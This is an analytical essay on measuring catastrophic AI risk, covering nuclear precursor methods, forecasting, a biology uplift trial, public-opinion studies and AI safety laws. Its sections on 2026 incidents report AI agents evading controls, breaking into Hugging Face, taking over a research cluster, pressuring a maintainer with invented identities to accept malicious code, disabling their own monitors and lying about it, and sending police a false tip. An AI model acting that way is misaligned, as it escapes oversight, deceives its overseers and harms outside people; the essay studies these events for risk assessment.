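Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts because the same physics covers impacts of every size. The energy of an impact is half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. An asteroid ten times as wide as another of the same material has about 1,000 times the mass, so at the same speed it releases about 1,000 times the energy. The same law of gravity governs both orbits. Even here, astronomers can't use this physics to predict how many people would starve after a large impact. That depends on harvests, trade and governments, which small impacts provide no evidence about.

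Nobody knows of a comparable law for AI failures. Nuclear engineers had no such law for meltdowns either, because a meltdown is not a larger version of a leak. They developed another method instead.

### Adding up near misses

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 in response to the Lewis review. The staff search reports from nuclear plants for precursors, which are events that would have led to severe core damage if certain other things had also gone wrong. For each candidate event, they calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that it would have ended in core damage given what had already failed. The event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 reports for the year, of which the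 staff screened out 141 as too minor and analysed 24.

Suppose a valve sticks open, and the core will now overheat only if the emergency cooling fails (a 1% chance) and the operators then fail to restore it (10%). The conditional probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Nothing melted, but the analyst counts the event as a thousandth of a meltdown. If 100 reactors run for a year, the full list might look like this:

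| Number of precursors | Chance of core damage from each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 15 in total | | 0.0015 |

Dividing 0.0015 by 100 reactors gives an estimated meltdown rate of 1.5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The analyst would learn much less from knowing only that no meltdown had occurred, because even at a rate of 1 in 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 reactors would run for a year without one.

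The NRC (1998) compared annual totals of this kind with the core damage rates that plants had calculated in their own studies, which provided a way to check those calculations without an accident. The programme is better suited to checking estimates for the whole industry than for a single plant. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim has always been to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants.

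A few severe events can still dominate the sum. Between 1969 and 2005 the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Only 262 passed the threshold, and three of those, including the Browns Ferry fire, had more than a 1 in 10 chance of ending in core damage. The published counts in each band imply that those three make up at least a third of the sum.

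The method also depends on knowing which further failures would turn a small failure into a large one. The 1% and 10% in the example come from a model of the plant. If that model leaves out one way core damage can happen, the events that lead to it will look harmless.

### Deciding in advance what a sign would mean

Where no such model exists, forecasters can still say how much a particular sign would change their estimate. Today's estimate must equal the average of their estimates with and without the sign, weighted by how likely each case is. Ord and colleagues used the same arithmetic for safety arguments that might be flawed.

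Suppose a forecaster gives the sign a 20% chance of appearing, and puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if the sign appears and 0.25% if it doesn't. The forecaster's estimate today must then be 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.25%, or 0.5%. Anyone who would be alarmed by the sign therefore has to be somewhat reassured if it doesn't appear.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this approach to look for informative signs of AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria, which eight superforecasters rated by "value of information". A question scores highly if the event it describes is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

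The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But there were only eight raters, and they had to make quick judgments about small probabilities many decades away. They also reported only how they expected to change their minds, and people may not change their minds as they expect to.

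The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that project, applied the same idea to epidemics in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

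### What the trial with novices could rule out

Test scores are convenient, but they may not show whether a beginner with an AI model can do anything dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) checked this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the rest could use only the internet.

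Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide enough to be compatible with AI cutting the novices' success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The result counts strongly against a fivefold increase, in which a third of the AI group would have finished. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect more modest effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

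Other parts of the data suggest that AI helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, though the range (0.74 to 2.62) again included no effect. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

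The trial is much less informative about rare outcomes. It measured the average effect on people who were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI. If AI enabled one novice in 100 to finish who would otherwise have failed, the trial could not have detected it, but that effect would produce 100 more successes among 10,000 people who tried. Newer models may also help more. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

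The trial also tested how forecasters respond to new evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before the results came out. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The results were therefore a considerable surprise, but the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

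This small change is quite reasonable, because the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which do not depend on novices. Forecasters said that even if a later trial found a fivefold effect, with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, they would only roughly double their estimate, to 0.7%.

The two kinds of sign also conflicted. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of troubleshooting, yet access to such models helped the novices little. Forecasters who relied on test scores alone would have raised their estimates too far.

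### The agents of July 2026

The incidents involving AI agents are closer to what the nuclear regulator means by a precursor, since something went wrong and further failures could have made it worse. In the best-known case, at OpenAI, agents in training began leaving one another messages through an internal service in May 2026, and some got onto the internet despite OpenAI's attempts to prevent it. One team noticed part of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the service in early July did not understand how far it had gone. OpenAI rebuilt the service and continued its cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents had found new ways around the controls.

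From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to find answers to the test. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

At the end of July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents in one of its own evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. It had run the same kind of cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the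 person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but this rate is unreliable even for that test. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Statistical formulas that treat the runs as independent would therefore overstate the estimate's precision.

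### Precursors, or products of the test?

Stuart Russell regards such events as precursors. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he said in November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He added that the next ones could easily occur in financial markets.

Others attribute them to the test conditions. The Breakthrough Journal essay compares them to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out when it will fail. OpenAI and AISI had both deliberately weakened the usual safeguards, and AISI had also given its agents internet access. The tasks themselves also contributed. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from a set that none of the company's models had ever solved. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible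 by legitimate means. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

The conditions do matter a great deal. Anthropic found three break-ins at outside organisations when it reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). That is about one in every 47,000 runs, compared with one in 12 at AISI, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because AISI also counted lesser actions. But a low rate is reassuring only if there are few runs. At Anthropic's rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 break-ins.

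Bad conditions do not explain every failure. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Anthropic's review found that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from its attack, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people.

The comparison with test flights also leaves out that these tests reached people who had not agreed to take part. AI companies routinely weaken safeguards to measure what their models can do, so a failure that happens only under those conditions can still happen again, and it could do more damage with a more capable model. The incidents are therefore good evidence about accidents inside AI laboratories, but weaker evidence about products that run with their safeguards on.

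People could have predicted the break-in from earlier events at OpenAI, but nobody did so in time. The messages and unauthorised internet access in May involved the same service and the same kind of behaviour as the break-in seven weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings.

### Incidents outside tests

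Most of the serious break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, including those that Google and Meta disclosed, but some other incidents did not. In October, two OpenAI agents on internal coding jobs disabled or weakened tools the company used to monitor them, and one then denied it, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. In July, an Anthropic model that was making up and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the website marked as spam.

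Ordinary use has produced many more reports, though most concern less serious failures. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving their users, had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) described its work. Software developers had posted most of them on the social network X. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 in July, nearly double the number in June.

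This rise is hard to interpret. The Hugging Face break-in was in the news that month, so people may have been more likely to notice and report misbehaviour. More people may also have been using agents. The July peak, at about 11 cases a day, was barely higher than one in March. Such counts show that agents disobey people outside tests, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out.

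### Why nobody can yet add up the AI near misses

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that could be the start of a precursor programme. The list contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this.

To follow the nuclear method, METR would also need to know the chance that each incident could have ended in catastrophe. Nobody can calculate that, because there is no agreed account of the steps from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe, or of what would stop it at each step. Without that number, the same count of incidents could imply very different levels of risk. If each of AISI's ten runs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the chances would add up to 1 in 100, but if each had a 1 in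 a million chance, they would add up to 1 in 100,000.

A second difficulty is that the remaining safeguards may fail together, as a reactor's pumps can, though for a different reason. An agent that meets one barrier may look for a weak point in the next, as OpenAI's agents did after the company rebuilt its service.

Analysts could apply the method to a large cyberattack, one of the catastrophes in the expert survey. For AISI's worst case, they could estimate how often people who maintain public software approve malicious code and how far such code usually spreads. This would give a usable estimate of the risk of a large cyberattack, though not of human extinction.

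### When the pattern breaks

Extrapolating from small failures to a large one fails when the large one has a different mechanism. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test. The incidents of 2026 include attempts at concealment and persuasion, which together are one of the RAND team's four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. The incidents provide little evidence about the other three, and many more cases of cheating in tests would not change that.

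It also fails when people repair what went wrong. When the NRC analysed precursors from 1982–83 more than a decade later, its staff pointed out that plants had changed so much that some of the events might no longer be possible. An old rate of near misses can therefore overstate the present risk. The same may be true of AI. AISI has begun to restrict its agents' internet access, and Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions.

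But a repair can also hide a problem without removing it. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, it erased the agents' messages, so the trouble appeared to be over to anyone who looked only at the service. The agents were still trying to solve the same impossible tasks, and within a week they had gotten into Hugging Face's systems. A fall in incidents after a repair is good news only if the repair dealt with the cause, and people can check this by giving new models the same test under the same conditions.

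## Does attention to worst cases come at the expense of present harms?

Many researchers who study AI's effects on society think that warnings about catastrophe are harmful. They argue that the time, money and political effort spent on preventing possible extinction would otherwise go to reducing the harms that people already suffer. People can make this distraction argument without denying that a catastrophe is possible.

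*Nature*'s 2023 editorial, as Price quotes it, compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute complained that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI harms now. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among those harms.

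In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few companies. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to their machines.

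Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one risk is not available for another. They objected to making extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as a statement signed by leading AI scientists and executives had proposed, but they did not want research on it to stop. Not everything can be a priority, they argued, because attention is also limited and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about.

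This argument combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Public concern: people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- Research money: funding for work on extinction reduces funding for work on present harms.
- Legislation: lawmakers who worry about future systems neglect current ones.
- Company interest: AI companies benefit from alarm about the future, and encourage it for that reason.

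In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) asked whether each supposed effect of existential-risk talk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. For example, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while warnings about extinction were spreading. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the warnings, and the extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument that existential-risk talk distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, although they accepted that some trade-offs exist. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) Their questions are useful, but a lack of evidence that the talk caused an effect does not show that it didn't.

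### What happened when people read about extinction

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Each participant read either five news headlines with short introductions or none. The headlines were about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

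The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table compares ratings of immediate harms between people who read these headlines and people who read none. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested.

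| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell, that for the perceived impact of immediate harms. The drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they are evidence against a large distraction effect but not a slight one. The question format may also have affected the results. In the second study, each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate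 harms. In the third, everyone rated all of them, which could have reminded people of harms the headlines had left out.

These results are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't stop people caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Ratings also may not show how people would choose between the two kinds of risk when voting or donating, since someone can give both 8 out of 10. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

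### Money and laws

Surveys of the public can't show what funders and legislators do. A parliament might work on extinction risk because a few ministers care about it, even if most voters worry more about their jobs.

Evidence about budgets and laws is also hard to interpret. Suppose a parliament would have passed ten laws on present AI harms this year, but alarm about extinction leads it to pass twelve AI laws instead, nine on present harms and three on catastrophe. An observer who could only compare these with last year's total of six would see growth and no sign that present harms had lost a law.

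Swoboda and colleagues mostly give evidence of this kind. Google searches suggest that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction spread. AI ethics organisations also continued to receive funding. This rules out a collapse in attention to present harms, but it cannot show how much attention they would have received without the concern about extinction.

Whether funding research on worst cases takes money from present harms depends largely on what the funder would have supported instead. A donor who moves a grant to extinction research takes money from a present harm of AI if the grant had been for work on algorithmic bias, but not if it had been for asteroid defence. A government body with a fixed staff is more likely to face a direct trade-off. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced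 that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is some of the clearest evidence for the distraction argument, because the government explicitly dropped a present harm to concentrate on what it considered more serious risks. But the institute's new priorities also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

California's laws give less support to the argument, because legislators there passed bills on both present harms and catastrophic risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the vetoed bill ignored smaller, specialised systems that could be just as dangerous. The next year he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and, within weeks, one on companion chatbots.

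Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that Europe was different. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his theory, but he offers no evidence that the extinction warning caused her to push for a weaker law. France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023 because, they said, such rules would hold back European companies.

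Sometimes a measure against one danger makes another harder to deal with, even when there is enough money and attention for both. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of models and training data. These might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

### Do companies profit from alarm?

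Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. From 1953, cigarette makers responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead point to future disasters. He thinks this makes current harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that the warnings help the companies, whether or not anyone intends this. He points out that a technology capable of ending civilisation can surely answer work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public, so they need investors to believe that AI will be extraordinarily powerful.

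In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with no stake in AI companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began campaigning, and some people who resigned from AI companies to warn the public risked losing valuable shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

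This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but it does not rebut Serazio, who accepts that they may be sincere. An executive can believe a warning and still benefit from it. Academic researchers are not entirely independent either. DAIR's statement describes academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley".

Companies can also profit from reassurance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay against making extinction a priority, is a vice president at Google. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of extinction risk from AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts warnings from people with money at stake should discount their reassurances too.

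It is also unclear whether alarm is good for business. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Amodei replied to a critic who blamed his statements for turning the public against AI. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he attributed the hostility to a long-standing distrust of companies and governments. If the critic was right, the warnings put off customers, although they might still impress investors. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation, since it may lead them to regulate more.

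Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes why the public finds AI companies hard to believe. When the companies warn that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains instead that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best what it will do. Skill in training a model helps somewhat in predicting what the model will be able to do, but much less in predicting how governments, armies and markets will respond.

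### When people ignore probability

Cass Sunstein gave the name "probability neglect" to a habit that could make worst-case arguments too persuasive. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when an outcome provokes strong feelings, people concentrate on the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. His main evidence came from experiments by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, published as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the median answers:

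| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rose 99-fold in both rows. The price of avoiding the financial loss rose 18-fold, while the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half.

In another of their experiments, 70% of participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star if they were certain to get whichever they chose. If they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 65% preferred the kiss. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project that repeated 28 psychology studies, did not replicate this result. It tested about 7,000 people and found a slight effect in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment.

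Emotion may not be the whole explanation either. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people respond less to probability when an outcome is not a sum of money. It is easy to calculate 1% of $20 but hard to say what 1% of an electric shock is worth. If they are right, even a calm account of an AI catastrophe could leave people unsure how much worse a 10% risk is than a 1% risk.

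Even after reading about existential risks, Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated them as less likely than immediate ones. More surprisingly, they rated the two kinds of risk similarly for impact. A ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much worse extinction would be, but the answers suggest that people may underrate its severity rather than ignore its probability.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that existential warnings had not led to sustained public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raised concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. A likely harm can therefore be more vivid than a rare catastrophe. A video of someone jailed because of a facial recognition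 error may move an audience more than any estimate of extinction, even though it doesn't show how often such arrests happen.

### When people treat small chances as zero

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1978, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told one group that the chance of dying on a single car journey was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told another group about the same danger over a lifetime of driving, a chance of about 1 in 100. In the first group, 10% expected to wear seat belts more often as a result, compared with 39% in the second. Likewise, a 1 in 1,000 chance of Harm B each year may seem negligible, but over 50 years it adds up to about 5%.

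Whether people overrate or underrate rare events depends partly on how they learn about them. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared two ways of learning the odds in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Participants chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. When the experimenters stated the odds, 64% took the certain loss. When participants had to learn the odds by drawing samples, only 28% did. Most people drew few samples, so many saw the large loss rarely or not at all.

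Readers of a worst-case argument are like the first group, because they learn about the danger from a description. People who rely on their own experience of AI are like the second. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years without seeing a disaster has a large sample, but nothing in it could reveal a danger from systems nobody has built yet.

### Warnings that do not come true

Michael Serazio opens his essay by describing alarm about a new AI model and the calls for a pause that followed, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. The open letter of 2023 did not predict a catastrophe by any date, so the lack of one does not prove it wrong, though many readers will conclude from Serazio's opening that the alarm of 2026 is no better founded.

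The higher the probability a forecaster gives to a catastrophe, the more a period without one counts against the forecast. If someone gives an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and none has happened by then, the evidence will favour a rival who said 1% by about 5 to 1. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade is much harder to refute, because ten years without a catastrophe would favour a rival who said 0.1% over someone who said 10% by only about 1.1 to 1.

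An audience may lose patience with warnings long before the evidence justifies it. Research on this "cry wolf" effect is mostly about weather warnings, and its findings are mixed. In 1996, officials ordered people on the South Carolina coast to evacuate before two hurricanes, both of which missed the state. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents and found that the false alarms had little influence on their decisions about evacuating. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a more serious effect for American tornadoes in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), tornadoes killed 12–29% more people than expected.

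Both studies concern warnings that people can check within hours or days. Nobody has comparable data for a danger that might take decades to arrive. People who warn of extinction can lose credibility, but they can't build a record of success unless they also predict smaller events.

Arguments about likely harms can earn credibility because people find out whether they were right. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected AI-generated fakes to mislead large numbers of voters. Narayanan and Kapoor later examined 78 known cases, found that half involved no attempt to deceive, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. That correction took less than a year. But a good record on familiar dangers can make people trust a forecast that leaves out unfamiliar ones, as Britain's planners did before Covid-19.

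One experiment suggests a way to limit the damage from false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice from a computer. People followed the advice somewhat less when it had often been wrong. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. One night without ice doesn't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but people can check whether ice forms on about 30% of the nights with that forecast. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe could make their forecasts checkable in the same way by giving probabilities for dozens of smaller events over the next two years, such as a cyberattack by AI agents that shuts down a hospital.

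## Which basis do AI laws and company safety rules use?

AI laws and company safety rules increasingly cover catastrophes. Most specify in some detail which harms they cover and how severe a harm must be, but hardly any include a probability. A duty usually begins when a model passes a threshold that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computing used to train it or its performance on a test.

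### Two kinds of risk in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, much as engineers do. The Act has separate rules for everyday harms and very large ones.

The "high-risk" rules are mostly about everyday harms. They apply to AI systems that sort job applicants, mark exams, decide who gets credit or help the police, among other uses. Many of these harms were already familiar when legislators drew up the list. Amazon, for instance, had abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down women's applications. Nobody has to estimate how likely a particular system is to do harm before the rules apply, because they depend on what people use it for. (A developer can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, such as one that only does a narrow procedural task.)

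The rules on "systemic risk" cover the most capable general-purpose models, which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce large-scale risks to public health, safety and society as a whole, including risks of "reasonably foreseeable" harm that has not happened yet.

Developers can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in 2025. Signatories must examine four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the traits they look for to find others. For example, a danger might develop fast, set off further harms, be hard to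 reverse or let a few people do disproportionate damage. A danger gets onto the list because of how bad it would be and how it would spread, not how probable it is, and worst-case arguments start the same way.

Developers consider probability at the next stage. For each danger, they write scenarios, trace the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". They then compare the model with a set of tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

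However, the developers themselves decide what is acceptable, provided they justify it. Two companies could make the same estimate, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, as reported in JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws define catastrophic risk almost identically.

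The full definition is in the text of the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

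- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Researchers usually set the threshold for catastrophe much higher. Saeri and colleagues used 1 million deaths, and Chin gives several million as an example. Under the state laws, even the 1,000 deaths from the regulator's Harm A would count as catastrophic if they came from one such incident. The legal thresholds for deaths and dollar losses are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths valued at $10 million each equal $500 million.

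The Californian law does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers generally call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have expected something like it. A risk is material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. Neither word requires the harm to be likely. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths is hard to call immaterial. A developer could more easily call a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths immaterial, because the expected loss is about a twentieth of a death. The law gives no figure for the cases in between.

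Legislators have also tried other wordings. New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. It also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that test would have ruled out most arguments based on improbable disasters. A separate Illinois bill used "foreseeable and non-trivial", which sounds like a lower bar than "material".

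The laws leave out many dangers because of how the harm happens, however likely or severe it is. All the damage must come from a single incident, which excludes the accumulative catastrophes that Kasirzadeh described. False information, power centralisation and competitive dynamics were among the five dangers that Saeri and colleagues' panel expected to be most severe, but they count only if they lead to an incident of one of the three kinds. The laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government and information that was already public in a similar form. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

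These laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure, whether or not anyone has estimated its risk. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and choose its capability thresholds themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state's Senate passed, also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. But none of the three definitions comes with a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back.

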